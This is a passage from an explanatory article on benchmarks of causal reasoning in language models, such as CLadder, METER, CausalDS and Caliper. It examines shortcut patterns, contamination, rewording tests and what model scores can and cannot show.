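Jin and colleagues then trained 17 models on items from the benchmark. Scores rose steeply, and the best model, a version of RoBERTa, reached 94.7%. But its score fell to 55.5% when they reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning, and to 67.9% when they renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The largest GPT-3 model fell from 85.5% to 65.0% with rewording and to 47.0% with renaming.

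These changes don't affect the statistics in the question, so the lower scores suggest that much of what the models had learned was tied to particular letters and phrases. Some of it carried over, since even the lower scores were well above the 33% of the best model without this training. The losses also varied by type of question. After renaming, RoBERTa still scored above 70% on direct causes, colliders and confounders, but only 45% and 29% on the two kinds of question about indirect causes.

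Reasoning models do much better without any such training. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025. They had the models follow the PC algorithm, a standard method. It links all correlated variables, removes the link between any two that are independent or conditionally independent given other variables, finds the colliders, and directs as many of the remaining links as it can. With the whole method in one prompt, o3-mini scored 66% and DeepSeek-R1 65%. Giving each stage its own prompt, along with the previous stage's result, raised the scores to 84% and 80%.

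In the staged version, o3-mini had an F1 of 1.00 for finding the links and 0.99 for finding the colliders. It did slightly worse at directing the remaining links (0.95) and worst at judging the hypothesis at the end (0.84).

These scores show that the models can carry out a procedure someone has chosen for them. Even the single prompt named the algorithm and listed its steps. GPT-4 did not have that help in 2023, so the jump from 29% to 66% reflects a better prompt as well as better models. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used the standard test questions, so their results don't show whether rewording would lower o3-mini's score as it lowered RoBERTa's. The benchmark also rules out hidden common causes, which are often the main worry with real data.

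### News and passages the model has not seen

Another way to stop a model from reciting an answer is to ask about something that happened after its training data ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced CausalProbe-2024, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in news from after 1 January 2024. The four models in the study had training data that ended between September 2021 and August 2023, so they could not have been trained on the articles. Each question comes with a background passage. The benchmark has an easy set, a hard set with misleading false causes among the options, and a set in which more than one option can be right.

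On the hard set, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% and LLaMA 2 7B about 50%. All four models did markedly worse on the easy and hard sets than on two older benchmarks, COPA and e-CARE, whose source texts date from before 2011 and before 2020, respectively. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* attributes the drop mainly to how recent the news is, on the grounds that news articles use everyday language and few technical terms.

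That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the hard set has deliberately misleading options and the new items come with background passages that the older ones lack. A fairer control would be to build items the same way from, say, 2019 news and check whether the scores recover. A new article can also report a familiar kind of cause. A flood that closed a school in 2024 did so for the same reasons as one in 2014, and a model can answer from what it learned about floods in training.

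The dates matter less with each new model. Current models have training data from well after January 2024, so testers who want unseen news have to build a new set from recent articles.

Li and colleagues looked for novelty in the causal link and not in the date. For their benchmark, METER, they showed pairs of events to three models, including GPT-5, without the passage that connected them. They kept only the pairs for which all three models saw no inherent causal link. The result is 4,145 passages, each with three questions that have five options. One question is about a cause or effect in the passage, another about the result of a new action, and the third about what would have happened if a past event had been different. These are the scores from April 2026, without worked examples in the prompt:

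| | Cause or effect in the passage | New action | Changed past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 91% |

Using one passage for all three questions is an improvement on benchmarks that change the text along with the type of question. When Gemini 3 Flash got the cause or effect wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage, whereas half of its mistakes on counterfactual questions were statements with no basis in the passage.

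Causal difficulty explains only part of the fall from 94% to 73%. The answer to the first question is usually stated in the text, so careful reading is enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other two questions and people then edited them, but what follows from a passage is partly a matter of judgement. The filter also selected pairs that GPT-5 found unconnected, which may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage compared with people.

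### Questions that come with data

Analysts are usually given a table of data rather than a list of exact probabilities, and have to decide what to do with it. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built around 15 well-known traps, including Simpson's paradox, selection bias, and mistaking the direction of causation. Each trap has five questions and five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows, for a total of 75 questions and 75 datasets.

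The five questions differ in how much help they give. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The models either answered directly from the raw data or first wrote code to analyse it. GPT-4o marked the answers against a detailed rubric, and a model's score is the percentage of available points it earned.

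OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the ten models, with 41% when answering directly and 43% with code. The averages conceal how much it depended on hints:

| o4-mini | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 61% | 18% |
| With code | 57% | 33% |

Across the ten models, code helped most with questions about whether a result carries over to other populations or settings, where the average score rose by about 14 points. The largest gains for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were on confounding and selection bias, where o4-mini rose from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1 from 17% to 47%. Code did little for counterfactuals, on which no model reached 20%. Weaker models often wrote code that failed, and Mistral 7B's average fell from 14% to 8%.

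The large gap between easy and hard questions suggests that these models could often adjust for a confounder but did not look for one unprompted. Some of the gap may also come from differences in what the questions request. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates with confidence intervals, and the hardest does not, so a model could lose points for leaving out something it wasn't asked to include. The marking is also fairly rough. Three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 of the answers by hand, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. Du and colleagues call this close agreement, but the difference is large for a test on which most models average below 35%.

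In a small experiment in the same paper, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a fictional drink that was either good or bad for health and was named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, whatever the name or data, so it was right half the time. A tester who had varied only the name would have concluded that Claude was robust.

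All of these models are old by now, but *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) reports scores for much newer ones on a similar kind of task. Its program generates a causal structure, simulates data from it, and has a language model write a story around it. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and the question is how irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but the data do not include it. The model being tested has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for. It can also answer that no set of variables is safe to adjust for, or that the effect cannot be determined from such data.

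CausalDS is unusual because it includes "cannot tell" as a possible answer. That is the right answer when the structure leaves the effect undetermined, and a confident estimate then counts as a mistake. The program can also replace an important variable with several noisy measurements of it, which makes the analysis harder without changing which effects an analyst could in principle determine.

As of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the main test of 100 tasks. It averaged 96% over three runs on the tasks with a single right answer, compared with 81% for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69%, but its provider's safety system blocked some tasks, and missing answers counted as wrong.

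Recognising which questions have an answer and calculating that answer were separate skills. GPT-5.5 scored higher than the open model GLM 5.3 on the tasks with a single right answer (81% against 73%), but its typical error on numerical estimates was almost three times as large. GLM 5.3 was also slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on those estimates, though it used about 46 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

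### Writing out the mechanism

In the benchmarks so far, the language model gives a verdict, a choice or an estimate. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires it to write a complete structural causal model, which a program then runs to check whether it behaves correctly.

Each item describes a small system of variables that are either 0 or 1. The model sees tables of what happened under several interventions and has to write a rule for each variable that depends on others. Suppose A is always the opposite of R, and B always equals A. Without interventions, nobody can tell whether B copies A or is set to the opposite of R, because both rules give the same rows. Forcing A to 1 while R is also 1 distinguishes the two rules, because B will be 1 if it copies A and 0 if it depends on R.

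The evaluation program runs the submitted rules on the interventions the model saw and on others it did not see. Two formulas that always give the same result earn the same credit, even if they are written differently. Batzoglou created 1,300 items from at most 400 underlying systems, since many items present the same system with more or less information. The "ordered" version gives the model the order in which the variables can affect one another, and the "hidden-order" version leaves it out.

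The strictest measure is the share of items on which every prediction is right, for both the seen and the unseen interventions. These are the results from May 2026:

| | Ordered | Hidden order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 12% |
| Conventional search program | 60% | 54% |

The search program's 60% is important for interpreting the other numbers because the data often allowed more than one mechanism, so even a perfect reasoner could not have expected to get everything right. The program found rules that fitted all the data it saw in 98% of the ordered items, but those rules often failed on the unseen interventions. GPT-5.4's main difficulty was finding rules that fitted the data it saw, which it did in 61% of the items. When it did, its rules passed the unseen interventions 56% of the time, close to the search program's 61%.

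To check this, Batzoglou added data to 100 of the systems until searches found no rival mechanism. Every submission that fitted the enlarged data also passed all the unseen interventions. Models still did worse when the order was hidden, so ambiguity does not explain that gap.

GPT-5.4 got most of the structure right. In the hidden-order items, its F1 score for which variables depend on which was 0.89, but it got the full set of dependencies right only 28% of the time. It would usually have answered a question about a single dependency correctly. Models also did far better when they started from a working mechanism and had to write a different one that fitted the same data and name an intervention that would tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 managed this in 84% of the hidden-order cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%.

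ReplaySCM leaves out much of what makes causal questions hard in practice. Its systems have no random variation and no unmeasured variables, and its items contain no stories that could mislead a model or help it. Batzoglou also did not let the models use tools. A model that could run code might write its own search program, and its score would then be weaker evidence of what it can derive unaided.

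### Other benchmarks

Several further benchmarks appear often in papers on causal reasoning. The table places them by kind, with METER for comparison.

| Benchmark | Kind | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CRASS | Commonsense | Say what would have happened in an everyday situation if something had been different |
| e-CARE | Commonsense | Choose the more plausible cause or effect of a short statement |
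| CLEAR-3K | Mostly commonsense | Judge whether one statement explains another or merely concerns the same subject |
| METER | Contextual | Answer three levels of causal question about one passage |
| CounterBench | Formal | Answer counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names |
| Compositional causal reasoning | Formal | Combine the effects in parts of a causal graph into the effect across the whole |

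Clarke and colleagues report that models that do well on CLadder score near chance on CounterBench, even though the two benchmarks are similar in design and phrasing. They also cite a 2025 study of compositional causal reasoning by Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1 was the only model that did not do worse as the problems became more complex.

### Matching the benchmark to the claim

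Commonsense items such as those in e-CARE are suitable for testing whether a model can recall causal facts. Their source texts are old, but this matters little when only recall is being tested. METER is a closer match for testing whether a model can pick out causes in a report it has just been given.

Formal items are the natural choice for testing derivation because they have exact answers and need no outside knowledge, but a model can learn their template. The RoBERTa model that scored 94.7% on Corr2Cause had done this. New questions from the same program would not have revealed it, because the test questions were already new to the model. Public generators carry this risk even if nobody deliberately trains a model on them, because copies of their output end up in training data.

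A long answer that a program can run is much harder to guess than a short one. A random guess is right half the time on a CLadder question and a fifth of the time on a METER question. In ReplaySCM, a variable that depends on three others could follow any of 2⁸ = 256 rules, so five such variables allow about a trillion combinations. The combinations are not all equally likely, and the data rule out most of them, but a model cannot reach a high score by favouring "yes" or matching a few phrases.

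The number of questions also limits what a score can show. CausalDS has only 34 tasks with a single right answer in its main test, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro means little. CLadder has 9,866 questions, which brings the margin below one point. But those questions come from ten query types and a few dozen stories, so the score measures performance on CLadder much more precisely than performance on causal questions in general.

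The hardest questions in CausalPitfalls and the tasks in CausalDS are the closest match for someone deciding whether to trust a model with the job-training data. Both require the model to identify, without being told, that a third variable matters. CausalDS also penalises the model for giving a number when the data cannot support one.

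## Checking whether a benchmark can be passed by shortcuts

A benchmark can be well matched to a claim and still have an easier route to a high score than the ability it is meant to measure. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues looked for such routes in CLadder. Their checks work on other benchmarks too:

1. Train a simple classifier on surface features of the questions and see how well it predicts the answers.
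2. Delete information that a correct derivation needs and see whether the language models' scores fall.
3. Delete words that a correct derivation does not need and see whether the scores hold.
4. Give the same models an independently made benchmark of the same ability.

The classifier shows only whether a shortcut exists. The other three checks are meant to show whether language models use one, which is harder to establish.

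### Answering with part of the question missing

The idea for these checks comes from natural language inference, the task that HANS tested, in which the right answer depends on two sentences. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a program on only the second sentence. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, such a program was 35 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The wording of the second sentence was therefore enough to predict many of the answers.

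A benchmark that passes this check may still have shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a program that was given only the second sentence of each pair and the last noun of the first. In one test item, a boy smiles at a camera in the first sentence and is crying in the second, so the sentences contradict each other. The second sentence alone led to the wrong answer, because similar sentences in the training data had a different label. Adding "camera" led to the right answer without revealing the smile, because the training data contained other children who smiled at cameras and were then said to be crying.

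Even if a benchmark can be passed by shortcuts, a model may have passed it without them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models that see both sentences ignore the first, by changing that sentence and observing the answers. They concluded that the models can ignore it but don't (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*). The evidence on CLadder shows a similar difference between the shortcuts models could use and those they do use.

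### Why word counts missed CLadder's patterns

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, applied the first check to 19 benchmarks for language models, including CLadder. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. The features were mostly single words and pairs of neighbouring words. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of answer options, they measured success with Cohen's kappa:

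κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means prediction no better than chance, and 1 means perfect prediction. Clarke and colleagues treated 0.2 as the lowest value that indicates a usable pattern, which corresponds to 60% accuracy on a yes/no test with equal numbers of each answer. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2, and two, on corporate lobbying and spatial inference, exceeded 0.6. Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was one of the least susceptible to shortcuts.

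The method adds up weights for separate words, so it could hardly have found CLadder's main shortcut, which depends on comparing two numbers. Suppose two questions ask whether a treatment increases recovery, and one gives the rates as 40% then 60% while the other gives 60% then 40%. The questions contain the same words but have opposite answers, and asking about a decrease instead reverses both answers. Adding up word weights cannot represent this pattern.

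Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models use the patterns that the regressions found. They compared models' scores on questions the regressions had answered correctly with their scores on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group. The researchers call this inconclusive because the questions in that group may simply have been easier.

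### Comparing the first two probabilities

Clarke and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike logistic regression on word counts, it can combine features, so "the first number is larger" can count for "yes" in one kind of question and for "no" in another. Its features included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, which of these was larger, their products, and the presence of 27 words and phrases such as "increase" and "instead of". They did not include the causal graph itself. The forest answered 87% of new questions correctly, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74 if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

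Much of that success comes from one rule. Many questions about average treatment effects give the chance of the outcome without the treatment, then the chance with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. The rule is to answer "yes" if the second number is larger, and to reverse the answer if the question says "decrease". Although the numbers are data, the rule relies on their position in the text, which is a surface feature. Clarke and colleagues found that this rule separates the right answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly, even though some questions contain up to seven probabilities.

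The earlier job-training table shows where the rule fails. In CLadder's style, the question would be: "52% of non-participants find work and 38% of participants do. Will taking part increase the chance of finding work?" The second number is smaller, so the rule gives "no". That is correct in the lottery story, where the programme lowers employment by 14 points, but wrong in the story where the group is a confounder, because the programme then raises employment by 10 points.

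Listing the numbers in another order changes the rule's answer. If the question begins with the long-term unemployed, 20% of whom find work without the programme and 30% with it, the rule gives "yes" in both stories, which is now correct for the confounder story and wrong for the lottery story. The rule works on CLadder because the generator rarely produces questions in which confounding reverses the comparison, and it would be useless if such questions were common.

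A model could adopt this rule without having seen CLadder, since anyone who overlooks confounding would naturally compare the treated with the untreated. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably had little or no exposure to CLadder. The largest, OLMo-3.1-32B, got 64% overall but 97% on questions about average treatment effects. Even the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, got 88% on these questions, compared with 52% overall. Scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence about causal reasoning, whether or not a model has seen CLadder.

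### Other patterns in the generator

Clarke and colleagues also read the program that generates CLadder's questions and found three more ways to predict answers:

- In one version of the questions, each of the 37 stories with meaningful names has effects that always point the same way, so recognising the story is often enough. A "hard" version reverses these directions.
- When two variables have a common effect and no other connection, neither affects the other. Every question about one's effect on the other has the same answer, whatever the probabilities.
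- For questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on the phrasing. "Does X affect Y?" is always "no", and "Does X not affect Y?" is always "yes". The question includes a correlation, but the program ignores it when it sets the answer.

The last two are less serious than they sound, because someone who sees in the graph that no arrow leads from X to Y, and ignores a misleading correlation, has reasoned correctly. But a reader who skips the graph and looks for the word "not" gets the same score. To tell these two readers apart, the generator would need to produce questions with the same phrasing in which X does affect Y.

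Language models can learn CLadder's patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained the four open models on public CLadder questions, rewarding only the final answer, with no intermediate steps, and tested them on newly generated questions. After 2,000 examples every model exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 every model exceeded 94%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the 32-billion-parameter one, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were learning something superficial. That is plausible, but the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so a model that had learned a shortcut could score as well as one that had learned the right calculation.

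### Deleting what the answer needs

The second check deleted the background conditions, the description of the causal graph, or both from the opening of each question. Without the graph, a reader cannot know which variables are confounders, yet the deletions lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that text critical to formal causal reasoning hardly affects the models' performance.

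One reason for doubt is that a model may be able to infer the graph after its description is deleted. In the fertiliser example from the previous section, the question would still give how often pests strike fields with and without fertiliser, followed by the rate of good harvests for each combination of fertiliser and pests. The layout of these numbers suggests the graph, and so does ordinary knowledge of farming. A model could fill in the missing structure from these clues and then calculate correctly. In questions with nonsense names, ordinary knowledge would no longer help, but the layout still would.

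Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability, the second, or all the numbers from the questions. Nobody can calculate the answers to the altered questions, so the researchers expected scores to fall to 50%. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above that.

Chance is not quite the right comparison, however. Collider questions don't require a number, and CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals depend on stated rules about what causes what. These two types make up 1,392 of the 9,866 questions, or 14%. If they counted towards the average, a perfect reasoner who answered them correctly and guessed on the rest would score 57%.

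Even so, 57% is below the 61% to 71% that the models scored. Familiar stories probably account for part of the difference. A model that knows smoking harms health can guess the direction of an effect without any figures, which takes causal knowledge but not causal reasoning. This shows that the models have something to fall back on when the data are missing, but not that they fall back on it when the data are present.

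A better version of this check would let the model answer "cannot tell", which CLadder's format doesn't allow. If the model still confidently answered "yes" or "no" after the numbers were removed, that would itself be a failure.

### Deleting words the answer does not need

For the third check, Clarke and colleagues deleted one token at a time from questions that ask only for an overall probability. They ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each original question and 100 times on each version with a token deleted. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%. On another question, almost identical apart from its variables, the model was right only 8% of the time. Deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised that to nearly 100%.

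Deleting "hard" damages a variable's name, so the edit isn't perfectly neutral. But a reader who could do the calculation would be very unlikely to switch from always right to always wrong because of it. The switch is therefore good evidence against the reliability claim for this model in this setting.

The researchers call the model in those two examples "GPT-5.2", which in their tables means that it answered directly. Runs with reasoning have a separate label. Answering directly, GPT-5.2 got 75% of these overall-probability questions right, so its erratic answers are not very surprising. With medium reasoning it got 99%, so in that setting it cannot be as fragile as the two examples suggest, at least across the wordings that the generator produces. The experiment would have to be repeated with reasoning switched on to find out whether single deletions still make its answers erratic.

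### An independent benchmark, and two sets of scores

If models had learned to reason about causes, their ability should carry over to another benchmark. Clarke and colleagues chose CounterBench, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, built from 1,200 yes/no questions about counterfactuals. The variables have abstract names, and fixed rules determine the answers, half of which are "yes". The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. Reasoning made no difference:

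| CounterBench | Answering directly | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.3% | 52.1% |

These results differ greatly from the CounterBench scores reported two months earlier in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), so they support the view that success on CLadder is specific to CLadder less strongly than they appear to. The paper introduces a benchmark of open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and uses CounterBench for comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench, more than 30 points above either of its scores in the table. The other five models ranged from 76.7% for Qwen3-Max to 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

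The prompt may explain some of this. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, and having to answer in one word could hold back a model that answers directly. The prompt is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which got 94.7% on CLadder, because that model can work through the problem before giving its one-word answer.

The models may also have interpreted the questions differently from the benchmark's creators. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and the question is whether C would have happened without A. Under fixed rules with no other causes, the answer is "no". Someone who allows for causes that the question leaves out, as a doctor or an economist should, might answer "yes" or refuse to choose. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every question would also score about 50%, because the labels are balanced. Counting its "yes" and "no" answers would reveal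 this.

Bad labels are a less likely explanation, because the models Wang and colleagues tested agreed with the official answers on roughly 77% to 86% of questions.

The strangest result is the random forest's. Clarke and colleagues trained it on CLadder, yet it scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above all the language models they tested, including open models trained on 4,000 CLadder questions, which scored between 59% and 72%. If the patterns in CLadder were peculiar to its generator, they should not have helped much on another benchmark. The forest also scored only 48.6% on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most like those in CounterBench.

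Most likely, phrasing also predicts the answers in CounterBench, in a way that happens to match a pattern the forest learned from CLadder. If so, CounterBench is a poor benchmark for ruling out shortcuts. A program may be able to score 79.1% without reasoning. Two of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, and the best scored less than seven points higher. Until someone runs the same models on the same questions with both prompts, neither the near-chance scores nor the high ones are good evidence about causal reasoning.

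### Whether the models learned CLadder's patterns

Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high on CLadder because they saw questions from its generator in training and learned superficial patterns from them. Exposure is plausible because the generator and its sample questions have been public since 2023, many repositories hold copies, and more than 20 other evaluations have used the data. The researchers also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. But they could not inspect the commercial models' training data, so contamination is likely but unproven.

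The rise in scores over time does not show whether seeing CLadder in training helped newer models, because newer models are better at most things. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training data predate CLadder, scored 71.0%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was released after the benchmark, scored 70.6%. If GPT-4o saw CLadder in training, this did not visibly raise its score.

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also did about as well on new questions (94.7% correct) as on each published set (94.1% to 95.2%). This is evidence against word-for-word memory, which would have helped only with the published questions. It got 94.2% of the "easy" questions right and 94.5% of the "hard" ones, in which the direction of the effects is reversed, so it cannot have been relying on how each story usually turns out. It did just as well when the variables had nonsense names.

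Scores for each question type are more informative than the averages. If the language models were using the same shortcuts as the random forest, they should do best on the types where the forest does best.

| Type of CLadder question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99% | 89% | 88% |
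| Average treatment effect | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Indirect effect | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| Direct effect | 81% | 90% | 91% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 94% | 93% |

The models' results don't match what shortcuts would produce. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than chance, while both models scored above 90%. On collider questions, checking for the word "not" is enough to get every answer right, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten wrong. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have found this one, since it is the easiest.

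The 9 to 15 points that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained from reasoning first also suggest that these models do the calculation. A learned association between phrasing and answer needs no intermediate steps, and the small models that Clarke and colleagues trained scored above 94% without any. The extra points must therefore come from something the GPT models do while reasoning.

None of this proves that the models derive their answers. They may have learned patterns that the forest's features do not capture, and reasoning could help a model apply a memorized procedure for each type of question. Such procedures would be easy to memorize because CLadder has only ten question types. Following one correctly would still be a form of derivation, though a narrow one that might fail on a new type. Clarke and colleagues are right that a high score on CLadder does not establish formal causal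 reasoning. They also claim that pattern learning is the most likely explanation, but this fits the models' results with direct answering better than their results with reasoning.

### Three remedies

Clarke and colleagues propose three ways forward. One is to build a data generator realistic enough that any pattern a model learns from it would also hold in the real world. They doubt anyone can do this without using real systems to produce the data. For causal questions, the generator would have to include strong confounding at least as often as real data do, so that comparing the first two numbers fails as often as it does in practice.

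Another option is to keep the generator and all its output private, which a past competition among causal inference methods did with some success. Privacy stops models from learning the patterns in training, but it also stops outsiders from finding them. Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's public code and discovered that the answers to its collider questions don't depend on the correlation given in the question. A flaw like this could go unnoticed for years in a private generator, so an independent reviewer would need access to the code.

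The easiest remedy is to train a simple model on the public data and report its score next to those of the language models. This baseline has to be strong, since one based on word counts made CLadder look fairly safe, while a forest of decision trees that could compare numbers reached 87%. Reporting the baseline for each type of question makes it more useful. On CLadder's collider questions, no score can beat the baseline, so a language model's success there isn't evidence of causal reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, the baseline does no better than chance, and none of the shortcuts found so far explains the 94% that GPT-5.5 achieved with reasoning.

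## Changing the wording while the causal structure stays the same

A tester can reword a question with a known answer instead of deleting words from it. The tester renames its variables, reorders its facts or rephrases its sentences, but keeps the causal graph, the numbers and the right answer the same. The original and the altered version are a *matched pair*, two questions that differ in one controlled respect. If a model gets fewer of the altered questions right than of the originals, some of its original answers depended on the wording.

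With placeholders for names, the confounder version of the job-training question becomes:

- X1 is settled before X2 and affects both X2 and X3. Nothing else affects both.
- Half of all cases have X1.
- Among cases with X1, X3 occurs in 30% of those with X2 and 20% of those without.
- Among cases without X1, the figures are 70% and 60%.
- By how much does X2 change the chance of X3?

The answer is still +10 points. A model that gives this answer for the training programme but not for X2 was relying on something in the story, perhaps an association between courses and finding work. The first line has to stay because the placeholders don't show what came first.

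Giving the rates for participants before those for non-participants would cause errors in a model that only compares the first two numbers. Rephrasing the question would do the same to a model that has learned to rely on particular phrases, as RoBERTa had on Corr2Cause.

The edit must also preserve the causal structure, which is hard to ensure. In a 2023 experiment, Zečević and colleagues replaced variable names with similar words, and the Luminous model proposed fewer causal links when "mobility" became "fitness". But fitness and mobility differ, so a different causal graph may have been reasonable.

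Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. If renaming makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the drop in accuracy is zero even though twenty answers changed. A model that answers "no" to every question shows no drop either. Testers should therefore report how many answers changed and how often the model gave each answer.

### Caliper

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) is the largest test of this kind on causal questions. It used 1,500 CLadder questions with familiar variable names, 500 for each of Pearl's three levels. CLadder lists the variable names in each question, and a program replaced each listed name, including its plural and other forms, with X1, X2 and so on in order of appearance. The program left the rest of each sentence, including the numbers and causal words, unchanged.

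CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks of everyday causal questions, have no such lists, so the program replaced every noun, using the same placeholder for the same noun in the premise, the question and the answer options.

Yu and Zhou tested 14 open-weight models, five small (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) and nine large (70 billion to about a trillion). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

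| Questions | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observation | Small | 51% | 51% | −0.4 |
| CLadder, intervention | Small | 62% | 54% | 7.6 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | Small | 56% | 53% | 2.7 |
| CLadder, intervention | Large | 64% | 57% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | Large | 92% | 62% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | Large | 81% | 63% | 18.0 |

The small models also did worse on CRASS and e-CARE, by 27.0 and 11.1 points, excluding one model that gave the same answer to every question. Among the large models, the change on intervention questions ranged from a 10.2-point drop for DeepSeek-V3 to a slight gain for Hermes 3.

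Questions about average treatment effects accounted for nearly two thirds of the small models' drop on intervention questions. Scores on these questions fell 10.7 points, from 72% to 61%. By topic, scores fell 21 points for stories about vaccines, 17 for obesity and 12 for smoking, but rose 9 points for stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models had been relying on remembered associations, such as the one between smoking and cancer, and showed little sign of causal reasoning without them.

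The topics fit this explanation only loosely. The drop was 18.5 points for stories about penguins, though it isn't clear that models know much about what affects penguins. There was no drop for stories about taxes, though people write a great deal about the effects of taxes. The five models also differed widely on individual topics, with a standard deviation of 15 points for vaccines and 20 for penguins.

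As a check, Yu and Zhou applied the same substitution to CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. If the placeholders confused the models, scores should have dropped here too, but the average drop on intervention questions was almost zero. The check is weaker than it looks because the models had little accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to all of these intervention questions, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance.

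### Three prompts that did not help much

Yu and Zhou also tried three ways of prompting the small models to pay more attention to structure, using the intervention questions:

- *Worked examples.* Five solved questions with their original names came before each new one. This cut the average drop from about 7 points to 1.4.
- *A form to fill in.* The model had to list the arrows in the graph, write the intervention in do-notation and then give its answer. The drop fell to 3.8 points.
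- *CausalCoT.* This prompt, which Jin and colleagues designed for CLadder, takes the model through four steps, from identifying the graph to calculating the answer. The drop fell to 5.1 points.

The drops were smaller mostly because the models did worse on the original questions, not because they did better on the renamed ones. With the form, accuracy fell from 63% to 57% on the original questions and from 56% to 53% on the renamed ones. The worked examples also made three of the models worse on the original questions. Only Qwen2.5-14B clearly benefited from the examples. With them, it got 72% of the renamed questions right, compared with 64% of the original questions without them.

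With CausalCoT, 48% of the replies contained no readable answer, and these counted as wrong. Many replies may have stopped before the answer because Yu and Zhou limited them to 256 tokens, which is very little for a four-step causal calculation. The result shows that this prompt fails with small models under that limit, but it shows little about what a model can do with more tokens.

### What else could explain the drop

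On the observation questions, the small models scored 51% with the original names, about what guessing would give, so renaming could not lower their scores much. The lack of a drop there is therefore weak evidence for Yu and Zhou's claim that renaming does not simply make every question harder. The average treatment effect questions may have had the largest drop partly because they were the ones the models had been doing well on.

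Some substitutions also damaged the question. In one example that Yu and Zhou print, the data still contain the phrase "drink coffee", but the question asks whether "X2 coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring. A careful reader could work that out. In another, freckles are labelled X3 in the data, but the question asks about the chance of X2, a label that replaced the word "treatment", so nobody could be expected to give the original answer. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it cannot be the main cause of the drop, since the drop depends on the question type and topic. They do not report how many questions had a mismatch like the one about freckles.

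Their formal definition of the test would have avoided this problem, because it has CLadder's own generator generate the question again with placeholder names, which would produce intact sentences. The program they describe edits finished sentences instead.

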